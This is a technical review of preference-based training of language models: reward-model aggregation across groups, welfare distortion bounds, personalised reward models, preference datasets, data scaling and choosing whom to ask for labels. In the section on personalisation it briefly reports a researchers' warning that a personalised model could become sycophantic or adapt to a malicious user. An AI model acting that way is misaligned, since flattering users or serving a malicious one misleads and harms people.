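One method first sorts labellers into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best fits their choices and refitting the models. Each training step then improves the policy for the group that currently has the lowest reward.

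Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on the preferences of two groups with conflicting tastes, both played by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the other group was ten times larger, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Judged by the minority's standard, the policy trained on the unequal data beat the starting model in 45% of comparisons, against 60% for the MaxMin policy. A single reward model with equal-sized groups gave 52%, so part of the gain came from the MaxMin method and part from the minority no longer being outnumbered. The evaluation used 50 prompts, and real people won't fall into two groups as neatly as these simulated users did.

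The worst-group rule lets a group of any size determine the outcome if it is the unhappiest. It is also hard to tell which group is unhappiest, because adding 5 to every score for the gluten-free group would fit their choices equally well but make them look content. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) avoided this problem in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* by using survey answers from many countries, which let them score each country's fit on the same scale. They warn that optimising for the lowest-scoring group can be too conservative, and propose giving more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far.

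### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether preference training at least does well on average. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the achievable average utility.

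They assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own, with utilities between 0 and 1, and choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(y_1)-u(y_2)))$. The constant $k$ sets how consistently people choose. They analyse one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons for the main bounds. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

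once there are many possible outputs. At $k=5$, where people pick an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 more than 99% of the time, this is about 2.5.

The proof uses a population that looks indifferent. Suppose 5% of people get a utility of 1 from strawberry cake and 0 from any other, while the other 95% get about 0.02 from any cake except strawberry. The strawberry lovers choose it nearly every time, and everyone else votes against it slightly more often than not. With $k=5$, these effects cancel and every comparison splits 50-50, so the data don't show that strawberry has the higher average utility, 0.05 compared with about 0.02 for the others.

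Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about $k$ for large $k$, and at most the square of the bound above, or 6.4 at $k=5$. With a limit on how far the policy may move, the distortion can grow exponentially in $k$. The exponential result relies on labellers comparing a very different mix of outputs from the one the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the two mixes match, which is closer to common practice.

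Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound, about $k/2$, with or without that limit. Instead of using scores, it looks for a policy whose outputs people prefer at least half the time against those of any rival policy. But given the win rates in the basket example and no limit on the policy, it would deliver wheat flour to everyone, because A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The guarantee relies on people with mild preferences choosing less consistently, so that win rates partly reflect how much they care. In the basket example everyone chooses consistently, so the votes don't show that one side mildly prefers wheat and the other can't eat it.

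Better data would help more than a better voting rule here. If each labeller makes one anonymous choice, the dataset shows that 40% pick B over A and 40% pick C over A, but not that the same people make both choices. Two choices from each person would reveal a group that avoids wheat. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of user exist and in what proportions, if the preferences meet certain conditions. A personalised reward model also needs data that links each choice to the person who made it.

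## Can preference training represent each user separately, and does it help?

A reward model can take the user as an input, so that its score becomes $r(x,y,u)$ and the same basket can score well for someone who eats wheat and badly for someone who can't. Training a separate reward model for each person would also achieve this, but hardly anyone supplies enough comparisons. The people in PRISM had an average of 5.7 conversations each (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*). Personalised reward models therefore share nearly all their parameters between users and estimate only a small set of numbers for each person.

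The simplest thing to estimate about a user is which group she belongs to. MaxMin-RLHF already sorts labellers into groups, and a new user could answer a few questions and get the reward model of the group whose answers match hers. Training needs several choices identified as coming from the same labeller, and the developer has to choose the number of groups.

Two groups are enough for the wheat example, but ten independent yes-or-no requirements (no gluten, no dairy, strawberries and so on) allow 1,024 combinations. If each combination were its own group, most groups would have almost no members to learn from. Later methods instead describe each user with numbers that can vary separately.

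### A hidden vector for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents each user by a vector $z$, a list of numbers with no meanings assigned in advance. In variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder network takes several comparisons from one person and outputs a normal distribution over $z$. The mean is the best estimate of the user's $z$, and the spread measures the uncertainty. The system draws a $z$ from this distribution and gives it to the reward model as an extra input.

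The encoder and the reward model train together, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_u)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big]-\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $C_u$ is a set of choices by user $u$ and $q(z\mid C_u)$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective with $z$ added, so it favours vectors that help to predict what this user picks. The second term pulls the distribution towards $p(z)$, which represents a user about whom the model knows nothing. The constant $\lambda$ sets how hard it pulls.

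VPL needs only a record of which choices came from the same person, not a profile with details such as allergies or nationality. For a new user, the encoder computes a vector from her answers without retraining.

Comparisons determine only differences between scores. Poddar and colleagues found that, as a result, different vectors produced rewards on vastly different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for all users. They replaced each raw score with the average probability that this user would prefer the output to others in the data. This average is again a Borda count, but for one person's preferences instead of a population's.

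The first tests of VPL used simulated robots and simulated users. In one task, a robot had to put a bowl in the right place in a home, and 100 users ranked five places differently. VPL satisfied far more of them than a single reward model did. New users answered only 2 to 16 questions, but training had already used 5,000 sets of labelled comparisons for a maze task and 10,000 for a table-top task. When the system chose the questions expected to reveal most about $z$, it needed about half as many answers as with random questions.

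The language experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Each simulated user was assigned one of these qualities and always picked the response that scored higher on it. With two such users, each labelling about 4,000 pairs, a small VPL model correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single Bradley–Terry reward model.

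The size of that gap is partly due to the researchers keeping only pairs on which the two users disagreed. On each pair, a model that can't tell the users apart is right about one and wrong about the other, so it can't do better than 50%. With four users, some of whom could agree on a pair, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. When all users wanted the same thing, VPL didn't reduce accuracy (77.2% against 77.0%).

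Each user answered up to eight questions from a fixed survey to personalise the model. VPL outperformed the single reward model even when a quarter of these answers were flipped at random. But every "new" user belonged to one of two or four types in the training data, so the answers only had to identify the type, which takes at most two bits of information. Real people may not fit any of the training types, and eight answers may be much less informative about them.

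### When the model ignores the vector

The objective doesn't force the reward model to use $z$, and in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the model often ignores it. They counted a component of the vector as active if its mean varied noticeably across the evaluation data. On the UltraFeedback data with four user types, VPL had no active components at any of the three values of $\lambda$ they tried, with either of two Llama models, so every user got practically the same vector. VPL's accuracy with the smaller model was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for a single Bradley–Terry model.

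This failure is called posterior collapse, and researchers had already seen it in other models with hidden variables. The reward model can predict many choices from the prompt and the two responses alone. Early in training the vector is mostly noise, so the reward model learns to ignore it. Encoding information about the user then doesn't improve predictions, and the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by outputting $p(z)$ for every user.

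A vector can also vary between users without improving accuracy much. On the data with two types, one setting of $\lambda$ kept 88% of the components active, but accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points above Bradley–Terry.

These results don't directly overturn the original ones, because Kim and Kim used much more data (about 111,000 training examples for the four types) and tested only positive values of $\lambda$, whereas Poddar and colleagues set it to zero for UltraFeedback. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because on the data with two types, the weakest penalty led to collapse and one ten times stronger did not.

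Kim and Kim's repair begins with an imaginary opposite of each user, who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. In a collapsed model, the encoder gives the user and her opposite the same distribution. In a working one, they noticed, the mean changes sign and the spread stays the same. This makes sense, since the two people disagree completely but have supplied equally good evidence. Swap-guided preference learning adds a loss that pushes the encoder towards this pattern:

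$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the mean and log-variance for the real user, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ are those for the opposite user. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss reaches zero when the means are opposed and the log-variances are aligned. The constant $\eta$ weights the second part of the loss.

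The method also uses a chain of learned transformations to turn the normal distribution into a more complicated shape, and the reward model learns to rely more on the vector when it carries a clear signal. In the larger model, the transformations alone raised accuracy on the four types from 57.2% to 59.1%, with 11% of components active. Adding the swap loss raised accuracy to 62.1%, with 94% active.

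The full method reached 61.6% with the smaller model, 4.6 points above VPL, but on two types the gain was only about one point. These results used up to eight comparisons per user. With two to four, the method reached 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for Bradley–Terry. All the users were simulated. Kim and Kim add that answering isolated comparisons burdens users, who may see no need for it.

### Weights on shared features

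Other researchers give the user's numbers a more definite job. Two methods from 2025, LoRe and PReF, write the reward as

$$r_u(x,y)=\mathbf{w}_u^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The $K$ features $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone, and only the weights $w_{u,k}$ are specific to user $u$. The delivery robot's hand-written reward has the same form, but here a network learns the features from many people's comparisons, so nobody has to think of gluten in advance. Training needs comparisons from enough people to reveal the features, each labelled with the user who made it. For a new user, only the $K$ weights have to be estimated, so a few answers can improve the estimate a lot.

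Suppose training has produced two features, one that is high for baskets without gluten and one that is high for cheap baskets. (Learned features don't come with names and may not be this easy to interpret.) Each user's weights are $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second. For simplicity, assume a new user's $w$ is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so the average is 0.5.

The robot asks her to choose between a gluten-free basket and a cheaper one with wheat. The first is 2 points better on gluten and 2 points worse on price, so the difference in reward is $2w-2(1-w)=4w-2$. The Bradley–Terry model gives her a 23% chance of picking the gluten-free basket if $w=0.2$, 50% if $w=0.5$ and 77% if $w=0.8$. She picks it, and makes the same kind of choice on two more questions like it. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them after each answer gives:

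| Answers so far | Chance that $w=0.2$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.8$ | Average $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 15% | 33% | 51% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 6% | 28% | 66% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2% | 21% | 77% | 0.72 |

Now the robot must choose between a very cheap wheat basket with features (0, 4) and a gluten-free one with features (2, 0). Before the questions, the average weights gave the wheat basket a score of 2.0 and the gluten-free basket 1.0. After three answers, the scores are 1.1 and 1.4, so the robot buys the gluten-free one. A question with one basket 2 points better on both features would have given the robot no information about the weights, because the difference in reward is 2 whatever the weights are.

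The table shows the robot's uncertainty. If the robot had picked the single weight that best fit her answers, it would have chosen $w=1$ after the first answer and concluded that price didn't matter to her at all. Lee and colleagues make this criticism of LoRe and PReF, which estimate a single set of weights for each user from that user's data alone. Their method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), combines the formula above with an encoder like VPL's.

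VRF turns each of a user's choices into a normal distribution and multiplies these together to get a distribution for the user, so choices whose meaning is clearer count more. A choice with half the standard deviation of another counts four times as much. VRF also learns a distribution for each feature, representing a typical user who cares about that feature. A user's weight on the feature grows as her own distribution gets closer to that one.

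During training, VRF also discounts predictions on which the features conflict. If $\mu$ is the weighted average of the feature differences between two outputs and $s^2$ is their weighted variance, the predicted probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Say a user has equal weights, and one output is 3 points better on the first feature and 1 point worse on the second. Then $\mu=1$ and $s^2=4$, and accounting for uncertainty about the weights lowers the predicted chance of choosing that output from 73% to 65%.

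### Does personalisation beat a single reward model?

Lee and colleagues ran several of these methods side by side, each built on the same small language model. They began with PersonalLLM, a synthetic benchmark on which the amount of disagreement between users is adjustable. At the most diverse setting, the methods predicted these shares of choices:

| Method | Users seen in training | New users |
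|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PAL, another personalised method, computes rewards from prototypes that users share. For new users, the single reward model beat every personalised method except VRF. PReF did very well for users it had trained on but dropped 13 points for new users, as would be expected if it fit each person's answers too closely.

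Even with users this diverse, a model given no information about them got nine in ten choices right, so personalisation could only improve on the remaining tenth. As the users became more alike, VRF's overall lead over the single model shrank from 4.9 points to 1.9.

The differences were smaller with real people. On PRISM, the single model predicted 60.1% of choices overall, VPL 59.2%, LoRe 60.0%, PAL 60.8% and VRF 61.8%. On a set of summary comparisons, with 150 training comparisons for each known user, the single model predicted 60.9%, LoRe 61.7% and VRF 62.9%, though VRF's results varied by about a point between runs. PRISM's new users supplied few comparisons, and VRF still led when the researchers cut the number to one, where its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points. With so little data from each user, much of the improvement probably comes from what VRF has learned about people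 in general.

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced VRF, and the other methods might do better if their own developers ran them. VRF's advantage also depends on both the discount for conflicting features and a term that keeps the features distinct. Removing either one lowered its accuracy on PRISM to 58.2%, below that of the single model.

VRF also improved calibration. On PRISM, its predicted probabilities typically differed from how often people actually made those choices by 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the single model. A system that has to decide whether to act or ask a question needs reliable probabilities, even if it ranks the outputs only slightly better.

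Rezk and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern more widely. According to Kang's (2026) summary in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, non-personalised baselines often match or exceed personalised methods, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting outputs. Output quality matters more to users, but most of the work on reward models does not compare it. The language experiments with VPL and its swap-guided repair measured only predicted choices. Lee and colleagues also used their reward models to pick the best of several responses. VRF's picks improved the win rate more than the other methods' did, including for users with only three to five comparisons.

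There is good evidence that preference training can represent users separately, but limited evidence that this helps real users. The large gains come from simulated users with a few sharply different goals. For real people, the gains are one or two points, and several methods show none.

Developers may also want to avoid learning some preferences. Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could become sycophantic or adapt to a malicious user, and suggest that designers list topics on which it shouldn't personalise.

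### What the other users have to contribute

A model that needs only a few answers from a new user has already learned its features from other people's comparisons. Kang asks what those people must be like for their comparisons to help a new user. He assumes that each user has fixed weights on shared features, and that the system has to learn both the weights and the features. He measures regret, the total reward that users lose when the system doesn't pick their best output.

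Kang's theorem says that total regret stays below a fixed ceiling, however long the system runs, if the users are diverse enough. If they aren't, any learner in a broad class keeps losing reward, and its regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. (That is slow growth: a million interactions would cost about twice as much as a thousand.) "Diverse enough" means that the users' weights span every direction in feature space that could change somebody's best output. A simpler condition guarantees it:

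$$G=\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\mathbf{w}_u\mathbf{w}_u^{\top}\big]\succ 0$$

The symbol $\succ 0$ means that $G$ is positive definite, so every combination of features matters to at least some users. If the network gets a combination wrong, the error will show up in those users' choices. This requires at least as many users as features, and the users' weight vectors must span the feature space.

Suppose all the training users come from a clinic whose diet excludes both gluten and dairy. They differ in how strict they are, but each gives the two features equal weight. Half have weights (1, 1) and half (2, 2), so

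$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 2.5\\ 2.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

which isn't positive definite, because the direction (1, −1) gives zero. Only the sum of the features affects these users' choices. A gluten-free cake with milk should have features (1, 0), and a wheat cake without milk should have (0, 1). The network could give both cakes (0.5, 0.5), and every score for every patient would still be right.

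Suppose a new user can't eat gluten but drinks milk. The network gives the two cakes the same features, so they get the same score whatever weights it learns from her answers. Even a thousand answers from her wouldn't help unless the network also relearned its features. More patients from the same clinic wouldn't help either, but a few people who avoid only one of the two ingredients would let the network learn to tell the cakes apart.

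The theorem covers a fixed set of returning users, so strictly it doesn't apply to this newcomer. The confusion is harmless for the clinic's patients, and errors that can't change anyone's best output don't count under Kang's exact condition.

The claim that diversity is *necessary* is harder to assess. Kang assumes that each user's best output beats the next best by at least a fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers, and that these functions form a closed and bounded set. Under these assumptions, a reward function that gives every user nearly the right scores also picks the right outputs. It is hard to see how an error could change someone's best output without affecting anyone's choices, so the diversity condition may never fail under the theorem's own assumptions. Kang also derives the fast rate for fixed datasets from these assumptions without mentioning diversity.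 This problem doesn't affect the claim that diversity is sufficient.

Kang's online simulation tested only a diverse population, so it doesn't resolve the question. It had ten users and ten features, with one run at each of three settings. Regret levelled off within the first 200,000 interactions, or about 20,000 per user. Regret can therefore have a fixed limit and still grow large, and real users would have left long before it levelled off.

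## How much human feedback do these datasets hold, and what does more of it buy?

A personalised reward model needs data from many raters, with each choice linked to the rater who made it. Most large preference datasets lack at least one of these. Anthropic's 2022 HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset came from only 115 raters and doesn't show which rater made each choice.

More recent datasets are bigger, or draw on more people. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and had AI models do most of the checking. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced a small set of votes on websites built by AI coding agents. The figures for MultiPref below come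 from *ResponseRank* (2025), and those for HH, PRISM and Community Alignment come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Raters | Labels from | Choices linked to raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | rankings for about 33,000 prompts | about 40 | people | only inside OpenAI |
| HH | 2022 | 169,352 comparisons | 115 | people | no |
| PRISM | 2024 | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 | people | yes |
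| MultiPref | 2024 | 10,461 pairs on 5,323 prompts, four votes each | 227 | people | yes |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | 40,476 pairs, 3–5 votes each | over 6,400 | people | not in the averaged labels |
| Skywork's SynPref-40M | 2025 | 40 million pairs, 26 million used | – | mostly models | no |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | people | yes |
| compar:IA | 2026 | over 250,000 votes, 600,000 prompts | public (over 300,000 visitors) | people | no |
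| Arena Webdev | 2026 | 6,858 comparisons | Arena users | people | no |

The dataset sizes aren't all in the same unit. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would contain about 200,000 pairwise comparisons if each covered four outputs. Community Alignment's raters picked one response out of four, and each pick seems to count as one comparison, although it shows that the chosen response beat three others.

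The number of choices per person also varies widely. HH has almost 1,500 comparisons per rater, Community Alignment about 65 and PRISM about 18. HH would be the best of these for studying individuals in depth, but nobody can tell which rater made which choice. compar:IA requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, so nobody can tell whether two votes a week apart came from the same person. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education account for about 32% of its prompts, so it probably represents students better than it represents the French population as a whole.

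The July 2026 release of compar:IA had 641,277 conversation turns and roughly 208,000 reactions, from which *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) extracted 137,293 French votes with a clear winner. According to Termignon and colleagues, answers from proprietary models and some open ones may be used for analysis but not for training.

### What more data buys

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained a policy with 9 billion parameters on more than 200,000 prompts, using reward models to score its outputs. Its results on mathematics and programming benchmarks improved quickly at first and then hardly moved, even though the reward kept rising. The prompts required no new human judgements, so this finding is mainly about training prompts rather than human labels. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the amount of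 newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made performance noticeably worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

More data did keep improving the reward model. Hou and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions per question (from 5 to 40). They tested the reward model by having it pick the best of several solutions to new problems. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question, and results improved almost linearly with the number of questions. But the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the experiment can't show how much data it takes to learn what people like.

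Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the return on preference comparisons directly. A reward model with 70 billion parameters played the part of the human rater. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The large model then scored the picks. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, the best score at each dataset size closely followed

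$$\text{gain} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

This curve flattens quickly, with half the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons arriving by about 10,000. If the curve continued, getting the full improvement again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits nearly as well (for the smallest model, it explains 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for this curve) and would put the figure at 150 million. No team is going to collect either number of labels from people.

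The same paper offers a theory of why. Suppose the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, so the policy can do no better than deliver the best of those that suit the prompt. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution improves only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. A limit $K$ on the policy's divergence from the reference model restricts the gain in a similar way, which gives

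$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. With little data there is no benefit in letting the policy stray far, and with a tight limit on straying, extra data is wasted.

In this theory, comparisons give no information about responses that weren't in them. Real reward models do generalise, and the experiment relied on that because its test prompts were all new. So I would not use the theory to explain the curve, though the measurement itself doesn't depend on it.

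The experiment also increased the number of comparisons and the number of prompts together. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect the same result from 300,000 comparisons on two prompts. The labels also effectively came from one rater with perfectly consistent tastes. The curve kept its shape when Aouad and colleagues added random error that changed about a third of the labels. But they didn't simulate raters who want different things, and neither they nor Hou and colleagues varied the number of raters while holding the number of comparisons fixed.

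Community Alignment would suit such a test, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts. It is easy to confound the number of comparisons with the number of raters by accident. When *ResponseRank* made smaller versions of MultiPref, it added one rater's whole set of comparisons at a time, since sampling comparisons individually could have left some raters with only one or two. This kept each rater's comparisons together, but it meant that the smaller datasets also had fewer raters.

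### Fewer pairs, more carefully labelled

*HelpSteer3-Preference* used about 40,000 human-labelled pairs to train reward models with 70 billion parameters. These models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a reward model picks the better response. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen scored 82.6% and 73.4% after training on 26 million pairs. With careful labels and a model nine times larger, *HelpSteer3-Preference* thus matched Skywork's scores using about 1/640 as many pairs.

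This comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of data quality and quantity. The starting model matters too, since Skywork's Llama-based model scored about six points higher on RewardBench 2 than a Qwen-based model of the same size trained on the same data. Liu and colleagues say their experiments show that both the scale and the curation of their data contributed to the results.

HelpSteer3 keeps only pairs of responses on which at least three raters roughly agree. Three to five people rate each pair on a scale that runs from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". The developers keep the three ratings that agree most and delete the pair if even those are more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something. The remaining ratings agree very closely (a weighted kappa of 0.89), partly because the filter removes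 disagreement.

Suppose four people compare the wheat basket with the gluten-free one, and all feel strongly. If three eat wheat and one can't, the filter discards the fourth person's rating as an outlier. If they split two and two, it deletes the whole comparison. This is sensible for checking a program or a historical fact, but for the cake it removes the information that a personalised reward model needs.

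Ratings can also differ by contractor. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from Scale AI, who handled the general, science and coding prompts, tended to give firm preferences, while raters from Translated, who handled the other languages, more often said "slightly better". The paper suggests that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

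### What a label costs, and whether a model can supply it

Zhang and colleagues paid Community Alignment's raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. If choosing among four responses takes three minutes, which is a guess, each choice costs $1.40 to $4.50 in wages, and the whole dataset costs roughly $330,000 to $1 million before any platform fees. Raters also wrote prompts and explained 44% of their choices. HelpSteer3 required three to five ratings for every pair, each with a written justification.

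Longer outputs take longer to judge. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes using the two websites, so its 6,858 votes took at least 114 hours of people's time. compar:IA pays no wages because its users volunteer, but the government still pays for the chatbots' answers.

AI models can label far more cheaply than people can, and developers have relied on them since at least 2023, when GPT-4 supplied the judgements for UltraFeedback. *HelpSteer3-Preference* argues that such a dataset can be only as good as its labeller. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on the original RewardBench, well below the best reward models trained on human labels, and it tends to rate its own responses, and those of models trained to imitate it, more highly than others. The paper also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists as raters in 2025,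 even though those companies had the strongest models.

Skywork's developers combined human and AI labels. People verified a small set of pairs, and AI models labelled a larger set to train the reward model. The developers then found pairs that the reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence, and retrieved similar pairs from a pool of unchecked data. They retrieved one similar pair when the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.9, four when the probability was 0.6, and eight when the model was wrong. A group of AI models labelled these new pairs after being shown examples that people had labelled. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through automatic checks with no further human involvement.

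It is hard to say whose goals the resulting labels represent. For each pair, an AI model wrote the qualities a user would want and a guideline for judging the responses, and human raters checked and edited these for the verified set. The raters could also consult AI assistants as long as they made the final decision themselves, which HelpSteer3's rules banned. The labels on millions of pairs therefore extend the judgements of a few people, partly framed by AI models. If the AI-written guidelines for cake recipes leave out people who can't eat wheat, labelling more pairs will repeat the omission. Having many reward models doesn't guarantee many independent sources of judgement either. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

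### Choosing whom to ask

A developer could let AI models label most comparisons and spend the budget for human labels on the comparisons the models are likely to get wrong. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), a way to divide that budget between people. An AI model reads a profile of each person and predicts their choices. Each label the developer buys replaces one prediction with the person's actual choice. A person's "utility" is the accuracy of the labels that represent them, so it measures how well the dataset describes them, not how well off they are.

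Nobody knows which predictions are wrong before buying the labels. WAPA therefore estimates the errors by consulting three larger models. If the first model gives a probability $\hat p$ that someone will choose a particular response, and the larger models give $\hat\mu$ on average, the expected squared error is

$$s = \hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2$$

If the first model gives a user with coeliac disease a 30% chance of choosing the gluten-free basket and the larger models give 90%, $s$ is 0.45. If every model gives another user a 50% chance, $s$ is 0.25. A method that selects the most uncertain predictions would pick the second user, but WAPA picks the first, whose label is probably wrong.

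The value of a label also depends on whose it is. It is approximately proportional to

$$s_{ij}\; w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

for person $i$ and prompt $j$, where $U_i$ is the person's current utility, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and $w_i$ is a weight the developer can raise for a group the application particularly needs to serve. When $\rho=1$, only the error and the weight matter. Lower values favour people whom the labels currently represent badly. At $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the settings in the main experiments, someone with a utility of 0.77 counts about 26% more than someone with 0.82.

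Ding and colleagues tested this on collections of synthetic personas, buying labels for 20% of the comparisons. For the African collection, with everyone weighted equally and $\rho=1$, the utilities were:

| How they chose the 20% | Average person | Worst-represented 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No labels bought | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| Most uncertain predictions | 86.8% | 81.8% |
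| WAPA | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Best possible, knowing every answer | 96.8% | 94.6% |

When labels are collected at random, the average rises in proportion to their number, so matching what WAPA achieved with 20% of the labels would take about 47%, more than twice as many. The figure is almost the same for the other three main collections. Asking about the most uncertain predictions raised the average slightly but gave no extra benefit to the worst-represented people.

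The advantage carried over to policies trained on the labels with DPO. With extra weight on a target group and $\rho=-5$, WAPA recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that a fully labelled dataset gave over AI labels alone, compared with 50–59% for BAL-PM, the next best method, and 40–49% for choosing by uncertainty. But WAPA led BAL-PM by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, which implies that full labelling improved on AI labels by just a point or two.

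Most of the benefit seems to come from finding wrong labels, and less from the welfare weights. Lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 without a target group raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth of the personas by at most 0.3 points. When the target group's weight was doubled at $\rho=1$, that tenth received over a third of the budget, and its utility rose by 9 to 10 points. But when the researchers trained policies under four welfare settings for two of the collections, each measure of how well the policies predicted choices varied by no more than 0.13 points. In these tests, the choice of whom to ask affected the dataset much more than the finished model.

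The "human" labels here were also synthetic choices already in the dataset. In a small study, 13 people ranked responses by how well they suited a written persona, rather than by their own preferences. WAPA and the fully labelled model had about the same average rank (2.30 and 2.31, where 1 is best), but the fully labelled model came first more often, 38% of the time against 27%.

WAPA is also least likely to ask the people whose choices every model mispredicts in the same way, because it depends on the larger models to reveal the first one's errors. If every model gives the user with coeliac disease a 5% chance of choosing the gluten-free basket, $s$ is only about 0.05, and her question goes near the bottom of the list.

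## Why does learning from a fixed dataset take so many comparisons?

A user can explain in one sentence that she can't eat gluten, but a reward model has to infer this from choices between grocery baskets, and each choice carries very little information. The model also needs more comparisons when it has more features to weigh, when good outputs are rarer in the data, and when training moves the policy further from the outputs that people compared.

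### How much one choice reveals

A choice between two baskets has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information. A ranking of four outputs contains six comparisons but at most 4.6 bits, because there are only 24 possible orders. InstructGPT's developers treated each such ranking as a set of separate comparisons in training. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that this works but that fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of a large dataset.

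A choice gives much less than one bit of information when people choose inconsistently. Suppose one of two baskets is better and nobody knows which. If people pick the better one 90% of the time, a single choice gives 0.53 bits about which basket is better. If they pick it 60% of the time, a choice gives 0.03 bits, and at 55% it gives 0.007.

The effect on sample size is easy to calculate. When $n$ people compare the same two baskets and a share $p$ of them prefer the first, the estimated score gap has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. A 60/40 preference corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. To distinguish it from indifference at 95% confidence, the gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, so

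$$n \;\ge\; \frac{1.96^2}{0.405^2 \times 0.24} \;\approx\; 97$$

A 55/45 preference has a gap of 0.201 and needs about 385 comparisons. Even these numbers are optimistic, because when the true split is 60/40, a sample of 97 people shows a smaller split about half the time, and the test then misses the preference. A study needs about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60/40 preference.

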